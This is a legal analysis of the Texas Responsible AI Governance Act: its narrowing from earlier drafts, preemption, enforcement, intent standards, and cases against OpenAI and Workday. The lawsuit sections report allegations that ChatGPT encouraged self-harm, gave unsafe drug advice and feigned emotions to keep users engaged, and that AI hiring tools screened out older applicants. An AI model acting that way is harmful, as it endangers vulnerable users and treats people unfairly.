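# The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149)

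## How a broad Texas AI bill became a narrow law

Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149, or TRAIGA) on June 22, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It bans a short list of AI uses and requires government agencies and health care providers to make certain disclosures about AI. The state attorney general enforces it.

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* applies broadly. Section 551.002 covers anyone who promotes, advertises or conducts business in Texas, makes a product or service that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system in the state. This includes companies of any size based elsewhere that have Texan customers. An AI system is any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs (content, decisions, predictions, recommendations) that can influence physical or virtual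 environments. A developer makes an AI system that is sold, given or otherwise provided in Texas, and a deployer puts one into use there. A consumer is a Texas resident acting in an individual or household context, not a commercial or employment one. A governmental entity is any unit of the state, or of a city, county or other political subdivision, that exercises governmental functions, except hospital districts and public universities.

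Despite these broad definitions, the law is narrow because of its intent standard. Most of the bans apply only if the developer or deployer intended the harmful result, and a couple apply only if that result was the sole intent. Most of them therefore don't cover harm caused by carelessness. The bill was broader when it was first introduced.

### Four versions of one bill

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative from Southlake, wrote the first version in 2024. As GovTech reported in *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft*, he emailed a 41-page text to stakeholders that autumn and asked for comments by November 18. The draft, Capriglione's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, focused on "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make or contribute to decisions with serious effects on matters such as a person's job, housing, insurance, health care or parole. It set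 rules that a company could break without intending harm. Developers and deployers of these systems had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Developers had to give deployers a written report on the system's known limits and training data. Deployers had to assign competent people to oversee the system's decisions, complete an impact assessment twice a year, and tell consumers which factors would go into a decision about them.

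Capriglione filed the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* as HB 1709 on December 23, 2024, and it was already weaker than the draft in most respects. It made assessments annual and dropped both the human overseers and a ban on reading people's emotions without their consent. The most important change was probably that a system now counted as high-risk only if the decision-maker weighed it more heavily than any other factor, so a hiring tool that mattered less than the interview would not have been covered. HB 1709 also kept employment on its list of serious decisions but excluded people acting "in an employment context" from its definition of a consumer, so it is unclear how the bill would have helped a rejected job applicant. However, the fine for an ordinary violation that a company failed to fix rose from at most $10,000 in the draft to at least $50,000.

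HB 1709 did not advance beyond its referral to the House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency on March 14, 2025, the last action listed by BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. Capriglione chaired that committee, so he presumably chose not to proceed with the bill. He introduced HB 149 on the same day as the referral.

The new bill, Capriglione's second *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, dropped the high-risk category, along with the duty of care, developer reports, impact assessments and risk management policies. It moved the duty to disclose an AI system to consumers from private companies to government agencies. Most of what remained for the private sector was a set of bans that depended on the company's intent.

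HB 149 as introduced removed the hard parts of HB 1709, but it also added new provisions. A ban on political viewpoint discrimination barred online services from using AI to "block, ban, remove, de-platform, demonetize, debank, de-boost" or otherwise discriminate against users over political speech. Another clause forbade AI systems from intentionally using deceptive trade practices. The bill also widened a consumer right that HB 1709 had limited to high-risk systems. A person could appeal any AI system's decision that hurt their health, welfare, safety or fundamental rights, and could demand an explanation from the deployer.

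None of these provisions survived intact. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, which compares the introduced bill with the House committee's substitute, the committee removed the deceptive-practices clause and the right to appeal. Removing the clause probably affected consumers little, because the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, the state's general consumer protection law, already prohibits the conduct it covered. Removing the right to appeal mattered more, because it was the only remaining provision in the bill that entitled an individual to an explanation from a company.

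The ban on viewpoint discrimination lasted longer. The House committee reworded it to depend on the intent of the person using the AI. It also exempted speech that violates a developer's or deployer's published terms of service, so platforms could largely have set the exemption's scope themselves. The Senate committee then dropped the ban. In its place, the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), dated May 20, lists a ban on developing or deploying AI systems with the sole intent of impairing rights under the U.S. Constitution. Since the Constitution mostly restrains governments, the replacement would do little for a user removed from a private platform.

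| | 2024 draft | HB 1709 | HB 149 as introduced | Enrolled Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care for high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Impact assessments | Twice a year | Yearly | None | None |
| Who must disclose AI to consumers | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | The same | Government agencies | Government agencies and health care providers |
| Right to appeal an AI decision | High-risk systems | High-risk systems | Any AI system | None |
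| Private lawsuits | Yes, over banned uses | No provision | No provision | Express bar |
| Ban on political viewpoint discrimination | No | No | Yes | No |
| Local rules that the bill overrides | On high-risk systems | On high-risk systems | On any AI system | On any AI system |

The wording kept narrowing until the bill's final version. HB 1709 would have banned any system "capable of producing" unlawful sexual deepfakes, whereas HB 149 required a sole intent to produce them from its first version. The Senate committee's text covered chatbots "capable of" sexual conversation while imitating a child, but the enrolled text, the version sent to the governor, covers only chatbots that engage in it. Section 552.105 still contains a remnant of the older bill. It presumes that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter," although the chapter no longer requires reasonable care.

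The House passed the bill on April 23, 2025, by 146 votes to 3. The Senate passed its amended version on May 23 by 31 to 0, and the House accepted the Senate's amendments on May 30 by 121 to 17. NY1 (2025) reported ten representatives against the bill, but that figure is from an earlier House vote. Opposition in the House grew from 3 to 17 even though the bill was getting narrower, and the vote totals don't show why.

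### Who pressed for the cuts, and who objected

Nearly all the recorded pressure came from people who wanted less regulation. The tech industry called HB 1709 too broad and burdensome, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025). Capriglione's fellow Republicans thought the bill's language, which followed Colorado's law on high-risk AI, was too restrictive, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Texas Gov. Abbott Signs AI Measure to Prevent Potential Abuse* (2025). Free-market groups had organised against the 2024 draft before he filed it. Officers of the National Taxpayers Union and Americans for Tax Reform were among those who signed a letter that the R Street Institute published as *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*.

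The Insurance Council of Texas, whose members include more than 400 companies, also sent Capriglione comments on the draft. Its witness, Albert Betts, testified at the House hearing without taking a side. The House committee's substitute bill then exempted insurers from the discrimination ban where other insurance statutes already cover them. This sequence suggests, but does not prove, that the council got the exemption written.

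At that hearing, on March 26, 2025, the only witness against HB 149 was James Czerniawski of Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, according to the Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025). In his testimony, Czerniawski (2025) compared the original HB 1709 to a Virginia bill that Governor Glenn Youngkin had just vetoed, and he quoted Youngkin's warning that the Virginia bill would "turn back the clock on Virginia's economic growth." The Texas Legislature's second *Witness List* (2025), for the Senate hearing on May 1, listed nobody against HB 149, and Americans for Prosperity had moved to neutral.

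The objections that match the later edits most closely came from NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses. It told the House committee that the viewpoint ban reopened a fight over HB 20, an earlier Texas law on content moderation that NetChoice had challenged in a case that reached the Supreme Court. It also complained that the bill's unclear definition of "intent" would make developers liable for illegal outputs that users had prompted. The viewpoint ban was later removed, and the House committee added a defence for companies when someone else uses their systems in a prohibited way. But the enrolled Act never defines intent, although most of its bans depend on the term.

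Some critics still opposed the bill after these concessions. In *Virginia Gov. Vetoes AI Bias Bill, Citing Industry Impact*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute granted that the March bill shed "the most heavy-handed elements" of the first one, but his institute still urged Abbott to veto the final version. Texas Policy Research had recommended a no vote unless lawmakers made substantial amendments, as it noted in *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149*. Representative Brian Harrison, a Republican from Midlothian, told NY1 that a "hyper regulatory approach" would put the country at a disadvantage against China.

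The clearest objection from the consumer side was that HB 149 did not let consumers sue. Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, liked the bill's focus on "real harms and not hypothetical sci-fi scenarios," but told The Texas Tribune that laws like this need to let citizens sue to be effective. The 2024 draft would have let consumers sue over a banned use and win a court order and legal costs, but it made no provision for damages. David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank that supported HB 149 at both hearings, saw the absence of such suits as one of the bill's merits, saying it gave industry "protection against a litigious hellscape."

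Capriglione said he narrowed the bill because he "didn't want to be overburdensome." He told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that Colorado regulates high-risk uses of AI while Texas aims at harm from misuse. Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, suggested to the IAPP that the sponsors may have cut the bill partly to placate Congress, which was then considering a ban on state AI laws. But Capriglione said he had filed HB 149 before that proposal appeared, and the largest cuts were already in the filed text, so Brown's theory could explain at most the Senate's changes in May.

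To show how penalties could add up, Capriglione also told the IAPP that an insurer whose AI tool wrongly denied policies to 5,000 homeowners might be liable for each denial. That example fits the bill he abandoned better than the enrolled Act. Under the Act, a wrongful denial is a violation only if someone intended unlawful discrimination or another banned result, and the discrimination ban exempts insurers that other insurance statutes already cover.

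### Local rules and federal law

Preemption means that a higher government's law overrides a lower government's law. The Act preempts AI rules set by Texas cities and counties, and Congress could pass a law that preempts the Act.

Section 552.003 overrides any ordinance, resolution, rule or other regulation that a political subdivision adopts "regarding the use of artificial intelligence systems." It applies whether or not the local rule conflicts with the Act, although some summaries, such as SecureWorld's *Texas Passes Most Comprehensive AI Governance Bill*, mention only conflicting rules. A city ordinance requiring employers to audit their hiring software would be void even though the Act contains nothing on audits. Read literally, the section might also void a county's rules on how its own staff use chatbots, though a court could well reject that reading. HB 1709 would have overridden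 only local rules on high-risk systems and replaced them with state duties. HB 149 removed those duties and widened the override, yet Dallas and San Antonio both registered in support of it.

When the bill reached Abbott's desk, Congress was considering a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. GovTech reported that one version would have denied federal broadband money to states that regulate AI, and Texas had an allocation of $3.3 billion. In his signing message for the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), Abbott wrote that he was signing "because it is unclear what federal law may ultimately say." He added that if federal law prohibited state enforcement, he would instruct executive agencies to take whatever action was necessary to protect federal funding.

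This message is a conditional promise of a future instruction, so it does not suspend anything by itself. The instruction might not bind the attorney general, who is elected separately from the governor and is the only official who can sue under the Act.

Brown thought "no version of this bill" could have survived the moratorium as Congress had drafted it. Capriglione opposed the moratorium and predicted "thousands of court cases" if it passed. On July 1, 2025, the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill.

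President Donald Trump then tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. His order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and attach conditions to some of the remaining broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the Act remained in force. The Act also looks like a poor target for the order, which singled out Colorado's law, because Capriglione had removed the Colorado-style duties from the Texas bill. The order also called for federal legislation to override state laws, but with exceptions for child safety and for state governments' own use of AI. Together, those exceptions would protect a good part of what Texas enacted.

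Congress could go further than the president, and the effect on the Act would depend on how the federal statute was worded. Reviving the 2025 moratorium would stop the attorney general from enforcing nearly all of the Act. A statute that displaced only state rules on how companies build and test their most capable models would have little effect on it, because the Act has no such rules.

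## A chatbot accused of encouraging suicide, and how the Act is enforced

On October 23, 2026, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state district court in Collin County. Some of the harms Paxton described are close to ones the Act addresses. He said in a press release, quoted in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026), that "vulnerable people have been encouraged into suicide" and that mass shooters had received help.

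Texas did not sue under the Act, however. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) lists two counts in the petition, one under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA) and one under the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act, which sets duties for online services used by minors. Hetzscholdt's *Texas's lawsuit raises credible concerns about OpenAI's misleading safety claims* (2026), an analysis by ChatGPT-6 of the 67-page petition, lists the same two. A suit under the Act would probably have been much harder to win, and Texas would have had to give OpenAI a chance to avoid it.

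### What Texas alleges

Under the DTPA, Texas alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither, and failed to warn users of its dangers. The state also alleges that ChatGPT "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety," and feigns human emotions to win users' trust and keep them engaged.

The SCOPE Act count is about children. Texas alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check, that the paid version asks for an age without verifying it, and that OpenAI doesn't give parents the controls the law requires. But according to the analysis published by Hetzscholdt, most of the SCOPE Act applies to services where users have profiles, interact socially and post content that other users can see. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't obviously fit that description, which may be a basic problem for this count.

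Texas relies heavily on incidents that are already the subject of other lawsuits. One is the 2025 death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager. ChatGPT allegedly told him that he could safely combine Xanax with kratom, a herbal drug. The petition also refers to the deaths of Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin, a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. No court has ruled on Texas's claims.

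The state wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each DTPA violation, the surrender of assets, and attorneys' fees. It also wants an injunction barring minors in Texas from ChatGPT and blocking new models until a court-approved evaluator approves their safeguards. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, called it unusual that Texas is trying to hold Altman personally liable.

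OpenAI told Smalley that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and add safeguards, and that it would work with states on AI policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company." This reply doesn't address the specific allegations.

### What the state would have to prove under the Act

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) is the chapter of the state code that contains the Act's bans and penalties. Section 552.052 forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage a ..." to commit physical self-harm (including suicide), harm someone else, or commit a crime.

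The state could easily prove that OpenAI develops ChatGPT and provides it in Texas. The section also doesn't require proof that anyone was hurt, so the state wouldn't have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is often the hardest part of a lawsuit over a suicide.

The phrase "intentionally aims" is a difficulty for Texas, which mostly alleges carelessness, knowledge of a risk, or a desire for engagement. In the petition, as Smalley quotes it, Texas blames OpenAI's "careless introduction of ChatGPT," and Paxton says in his press release that the company acted "despite knowing the dangers." A company that releases a chatbot knowing it will occasionally encourage a suicidal user is risking people's lives, but it isn't aiming at their suicide. Nelson's case fits the section even less well, because ChatGPT allegedly advised that the drugs were safe.

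The section would clearly cover a company that built a chatbot to talk people into killing themselves. The case is harder if a company discovers that its chatbot agrees with suicidal users and keeps it that way because agreement increases usage. Texas could argue that "intentionally aims" describes the manner of deployment and not the company's state of mind, so a design that predictably encourages suicide would violate the section. It could add that, under section 551.003, courts must read the Act broadly to protect people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks." This argument would probably fail, because a manner of deployment has no aims apart from those of the people who chose it, and because a ban on foreseeable harm would largely restore the duty of care that Capriglione had removed.

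Section 552.002 would also help OpenAI. It bars courts from reading the chapter to impose a requirement that harms anyone's rights or freedoms, including free speech. Taken literally, this would prevent courts from enforcing any of the chapter's bans, since every ban restricts someone's freedom. A court would presumably read it more narrowly. OpenAI could argue that the clause limits section 552.052 to speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed states to punish advocacy of lawbreaking only where it is directed at, and likely to produce, imminent lawless action. Much of what a chatbot might say to "encourage" someone wouldn't meet that test. But courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech at all.

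OpenAI might also invoke section 552.105(e)(1), under which a defendant isn't liable if "another person uses the artificial intelligence system" in a manner the chapter prohibits. This wording fits the shooting cases badly, because the chapter mostly prohibits developing, deploying and distributing AI systems, and it doesn't prohibit a private individual from asking a chatbot about guns or suicide. OpenAI would have a defence if a business customer used its model to build a chatbot meant to encourage self-harm, because the customer would then be the violator.

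### From complaint to penalty

Section 552.101 gives the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce the chapter, apart from some licensing sanctions, and rules out private lawsuits under it. A Texan who believes that a chatbot's developer intended to encourage suicide can therefore only complain and hope that the attorney general acts.

The Act requires the attorney general to provide an online form for complaints, and set a deadline of September 1, 2026, eight months after the Act took effect. HB 149 also excuses state agencies from mandatory duties in any year for which they receive no specific funding, so the deadline may not have been binding.

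It is unclear whether a complaint form specific to the Act is online. In June 2026, a version of the Texas Attorney General's complaint page directed complaints about AI systems to a general privacy form and did not mention the Act. A separate 2025 law, which Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page* (2025) reproduces, also requires the attorney general to take AI complaints online and pass them to the Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency. The privacy form may have been meant for complaints under that law.

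The distinction between forms matters because section 552.103 lets the attorney general issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order for information before any lawsuit, after receiving a complaint "through the online mechanism" that the Act requires. A newspaper report or an emailed tip would not be enough, and a company could argue that a complaint on the wrong form isn't either. Once the right form exists, the requirement is easy to meet, because the complaint need only allege a violation.

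The attorney general can then ask for:

- a high-level description of the system's purpose, intended use, deployment context and benefits
- the type of data used to program or train it
- the categories of its inputs, and a description of its outputs
- the metrics the company uses to evaluate it, and its known limitations
- a high-level description of monitoring and safeguards after deployment
- any other relevant documents "reasonably necessary" for the investigation.

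Most of these items would show how a chatbot works but little about why its developer built it that way. To prove intent, the attorney general would want internal emails and records of design decisions, and would have to get them under the last item.

If the attorney general concludes that someone has violated the Act, section 552.104 requires the attorney general to send them a written notice identifying the provisions at issue. The recipient then has 60 days to fix the violation and avoid a lawsuit. It must also send a written statement that it has cured the violation, documented how, and changed its internal policies where necessary. A developer could retrain its chatbot within 60 days but couldn't reverse a death, and because the Act doesn't define "cure," it is unclear whether fixing the product would be enough.

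**Lawsuit.** If the violation remains, the attorney general can sue for penalties, an injunction against further violations, and legal and investigative costs. The penalties under section 552.105 are:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the court considers curable, or for breaching a cure statement
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that the court considers uncurable
- $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continued violation.

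Three uncurable violations would therefore cost $240,000 to $600,000. A separate violation that continued for 30 days would add $60,000 to $1.2 million, for a total of $300,000 to $1.8 million. That could ruin a small developer, but it is negligible for OpenAI, which Texas says is worth over $1.4 trillion. The Act doesn't settle how to count violations, and the total could be far higher if a court counted each user or conversation as one. The attorney general can't collect penalties over a system that nobody has deployed.

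After a court finds a violation, the attorney general can recommend that a state agency also punish the violator if they hold a licence, registration or certificate from that agency. The agency can suspend or revoke the licence and impose a penalty of up to $100,000. These sanctions are a serious threat to a doctor, but not to a software company that needs no state licence.

### Defences for companies that find their own violations

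Section 552.105(e)(2) protects a defendant that discovers a violation through feedback from someone who believes one has occurred, through testing (including attempts to make the system misbehave), by following state agency guidelines, or through an internal review. An internal review counts only if the defendant also substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as the generative AI profile from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

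This is narrower than a general safe harbour for companies that follow NIST's framework. Adopting the framework alone doesn't protect a company that learns of its violation from the attorney general's investigation. A company that finds the violation by testing doesn't need to follow the framework to be protected. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) stays closer to the text, describing a safe harbour for violations that companies discover themselves.

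The defence is still generous in some ways. It doesn't expressly require the company to fix or report what it found. The feedback can also come from any "other person who believes a violation has occurred." Read literally, that could include the attorney general, whose notice of violation would then give the company a defence. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the penalties nearly useless.

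This defence is also an odd match for bans that depend on intent, since a company usually knows what it intended without running a test. The defence could matter if a rogue employee built something that managers didn't know about. It is better suited to the Act's disclosure duties, which an organisation can breach by accident.

The presumption of reasonable care left over from HB 1709 is even less useful. The Act has no duty of care, so the attorney general could rebut the presumption and still not have proved a violation. At most, a developer might cite its care as evidence that it didn't intend the harm.

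### Why Texas might have preferred the DTPA

| | The Act, section 552.052 | DTPA |
|---|---|---|
| Main thing to prove | An intentional aim to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | A false, misleading or deceptive practice |
| Penalty per violation | $10,000 to $200,000, plus daily penalties if continued | Up to $10,000 |
| Warning before a state lawsuit | 60 days | Usually 7 days |
| Does fixing the problem prevent the lawsuit? | Yes, if done in time | No |
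| Trigger for an investigative demand | A complaint through the Act's online form | Reasonable belief |
| Can consumers sue? | No | Yes, in some cases |

The size of the penalties doesn't explain the choice. The Act's minimum penalty for a single violation equals the DTPA's maximum, and one uncurable violation can cost 20 times that amount. The DTPA could still produce a larger total if Texas can count each deceptive statement or affected user as a separate violation and there are many of them.

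The burden of proof is a much better explanation. Under the DTPA, Texas can compare OpenAI's public statements, such as its claim that it built ChatGPT with safety in mind, with how ChatGPT behaves. It doesn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted users to hurt themselves. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) reports that the state claims it can pursue a deceptive practice even if no consumer relied on it or suffered harm. OpenAI can contest that interpretation. Intent may also matter to part of the case, because the DTPA's provision on withholding known information requires an intent to induce a transaction, but an intent to sell subscriptions is far easier to prove than an intent to cause suicides.

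The notice rules also favor suing under the DTPA rather than the Act. Section 17.47 of the Business and Commerce Code generally requires the state to contact a business at least seven days before a DTPA suit, with exceptions for emergencies and some other cases. The suit can proceed even if the business stops the conduct. Under the Act, OpenAI could have used the 60-day notice period to change ChatGPT and then argued that Texas could no longer sue. If Paxton had sent a notice on October 23 instead of filing suit, he couldn't have sued under the Act until December 22, after the November election in which he was running for the U.S. Senate. He could have avoided that delay by sending a notice in the summer, so the election by itself does little to explain why he chose the DTPA.

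The attorney general can also investigate more easily under the DTPA. In *Texas v. PFLAG Inc.*, the Texas Supreme Court confirmed that the attorney general can issue DTPA demands based on a reasonable belief, without proof, and limited how far courts can review them at that stage (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2026, *AG Watch*). These demands don't require an online complaint.

Two other limits of the Act would have weakened Texas's case. The Act took effect on January 1, 2026, so it probably doesn't apply to the conduct behind the 2025 incidents that make up much of the petition. It also authorises injunctions only against further violations of its own chapter. An order to keep all minors off ChatGPT, or to have an outside evaluator approve every new model, would be hard to justify as a way to stop intentional encouragement of suicide.

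Still, Texas could have added a claim under the Act after giving notice, and it may yet do so. It may have left the claim out partly from habit. In February 2026, Paxton sued the social media company Snap in the same county and under the same two laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety*. Texas also had a recent example to follow, because Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026).

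### Enforcement so far, and a new attorney general

There appears to have been no public enforcement action under the Act by early December 2026, though Paxton was pursuing technology companies in other ways. Within days in May, he sued Netflix, Meta and WhatsApp under the DTPA and opened an investigation into Meta's AI-powered smart glasses, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026). Hudson Cook's *Texas AG Opens Investigation into AI Developers for Allegedly Misleading Children* describes demands he sent to chatbot companies under consumer protection law in August 2025, before the Act took effect, over products allegedly presented as mental health services.

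The Act may have been used even though there are no public cases. The attorney general doesn't have to publish notices of violation, and a company that cures a violation within 60 days may never appear in court records. The Act could therefore be changing some companies' behaviour without the public knowing, though there is no direct evidence of this.

Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, so enforcement also depends heavily on who holds the office. Klibanoff noted that Elon Musk, whose AI chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT, was funding Paxton's Senate campaign, and that Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok. This doesn't show that the donations influenced Paxton.

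Texas elected a new attorney general in November 2026. Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* reports that the incoming attorney general and governor have pledged more industry regulation and consumer protections. It is unclear from these broad pledges whether the new attorney general would use the Act or continue to rely on the DTPA. The new attorney general could make the complaint form easier to find, send more notices, and test how courts read "intentionally aims." A new law would be needed to remove the intent standard or the 60-day cure period, or to let consumers sue.

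## Biased hiring tools, sexual deepfakes and the proof of intent

The ban on encouraging suicide and five other bans in the Act depend on intent, but the Texas Legislature didn't use the same test for all of them.

| Section | Who must obey it | What it bans | Mental test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 552.053 | Governments only | Social scoring | Intent to calculate or assign a social score |
| 552.055 | Anyone | Impairing rights under the U.S. Constitution | Sole intent |
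| 552.056 | Anyone, with exemptions for insurers and banks | Discrimination against a protected class | Intent to unlawfully discriminate |
| 552.057(1) | Anyone | Producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes | Sole intent |
| 552.057(2) | Anyone | Sexual text chat in the persona of a child | "Intentionally" developing or distributing the system |

A court might borrow its definition of intent from the Texas Penal Code. Under the code, a person intends a result if causing it is their "conscious objective or desire," and causes it knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is reasonably certain to cause it. A company that knows its software turns away older people, but would prefer that it didn't, is acting knowingly but not intentionally.

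The social scoring ban is probably the easiest to violate, because a government only has to intend to score people, even if it intends no harm. Suppose a city ranks residents by how often they return library books late and uses the ranking to decide who gets a parking permit. The city would violate section 552.053 even if it thought the system was fair, because the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated context. The section also covers scores that may lead to disproportionate treatment or infringe legal rights. A private company could use the same ranking without violating the section.

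Sole intent is much harder to prove because any second purpose is a defence. If a city used AI to delete its critics' comments from its website, it could say it also wanted to remove spam.

The ban on sexual chat in a child's persona is ambiguous about what a company must intend. "Intentionally" comes just before "develop or distribute," so the state could argue that a company breaks the ban by releasing the chatbot on purpose, even if it didn't want the chatbot to play a child. The company would answer that this reading makes "intentionally" pointless, because nobody develops a chatbot by accident. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, a law-firm summary, wrongly describes the ban as covering any system "capable of engaging" in such chats, which is wording from an earlier version of the bill.

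### A résumé screener that rejects older applicants

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in a California federal court in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

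His main theory is disparate impact, in which a practice that is neutral on its face produces worse results for a protected group. Suppose 200 people under 40 and 200 people over 40 apply for similar jobs, and a screening tool advances 100 of the younger group and 60 of the older one. The pass rates are 50% and 30%, a ratio of 0.6. Federal guidelines on race and sex treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, and the same calculation works for age. If age made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

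The applicants would also have to show which practice caused the gap. The employer could still win by justifying the practice, for example by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. But the applicants wouldn't have to prove that anyone wanted to reject older people.

In an early ruling, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley's disparate impact claims proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects. Lin held that this knowledge isn't enough to show intent, but Mobley could ask to restore those claims if he later found evidence of intent.

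Section 552.056 would put the Texas attorney general in much the same position. It bans developing or deploying an AI system with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and under it a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to show that intent. The 50% and 30% pass rates could therefore still support a case alongside other evidence, such as an email asking for "digital natives" or a decision to keep graduation year as an input after a test showed that it excluded older people. A company that picked the more skewed of two equally accurate models would also need to explain that choice.

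Even the disparity can be hard to prove. A federal age discrimination suit can proceed as a "collective," which people join by opting in. Lin provisionally approved one in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), and more than 15,000 people have joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the members, and that the plaintiffs' expert couldn't analyse age because the data doesn't include it. It also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that hadn't. The hearing is on March 9, 2027. Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false and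 that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes."

### What the Act adds to existing discrimination law

The Act bans only discrimination that already violates state or federal law, so it mainly adds a clearer way to hold software developers liable. Lin asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor whose tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges without the employers' knowledge. The employers would have no intent to discriminate, and Workday argued that a vendor isn't an employer. That could leave no one liable, but Lin held that a vendor can be liable as the employers' agent if they hand hiring functions over to it. Under the Act, the attorney general wouldn't need the agency theory, because section 552.056 applies to developers directly.

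But a rejected applicant might have trouble starting an investigation. The Act's complaint form is for consumers, a term that excludes people acting in an employment context, so an employer could argue that a job applicant's complaint doesn't allow the attorney general to demand information. A court might well reject that argument, because the discrimination ban protects classes of people, not just consumers.

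The exemptions for insurers and banks differ in scope. The insurance exemption, which also covers developers whose systems insurers use, applies only to insurance services, so it wouldn't protect an insurer's hiring tool. A federally insured bank is deemed to comply with section 552.056 if it follows all federal and state banking laws. This provision isn't limited to banking services, so it might protect a bank's hiring tool, but a bank that broke an unrelated banking rule might lose its protection.

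Other discrimination laws still apply to all of these companies. For hiring, they include Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, the Americans with Disabilities Act and chapter 21 of the Texas Labor Code. Fair housing and fair lending laws cover many decisions about tenants and borrowers. HB 149's bar on private lawsuits doesn't stop anyone from suing under these laws.

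Older applicants in Texas may not be able to bring disparate impact claims, though. Two federal appeals courts have held that the ADEA allows such claims from employees but not from job applicants, HR Dive reported. Neither court covers Texas, and Lin took the opposite view. The AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of the retirees' group AARP, also argued for allowing the claims, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026). Federal agencies are unlikely to help much, because President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to give disparate impact cases low priority.

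### How Colorado would treat the same screener

Colorado's 2024 AI law, the model for HB 1709, never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments.

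The new law still gives a rejected applicant much more than the Act does. It expressly covers job applicants, and it applies if an automated tool was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. An employer must then:

- give notice that it uses the tool
- explain a rejection within 30 days, including the tool's role in it
- let the applicant correct inaccurate personal data
- offer reconsideration by a trained person with authority to overrule the tool, as far as is commercially reasonable.

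Colorado doesn't have to prove intent to enforce these duties. An employer that forgot to send the explanations would violate the law even if its tool were fair.

In other ways, Colorado's law has become more like Texas's. Only the state attorney general can enforce the new law, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation. But the attorney general can skip this period for knowing or repeated violations, and the right to cure expires in 2030. The law also leaves disparate impact to existing discrimination law instead of making it illegal itself, and requires courts to divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault.

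A lawsuit could delay enforcement in Colorado. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the state's 2024 law in federal court, and the judge barred the state from enforcing that law or its replacement until 14 days after a ruling on a motion xAI was expected to file.

### Grok, "nudify" apps and sole intent

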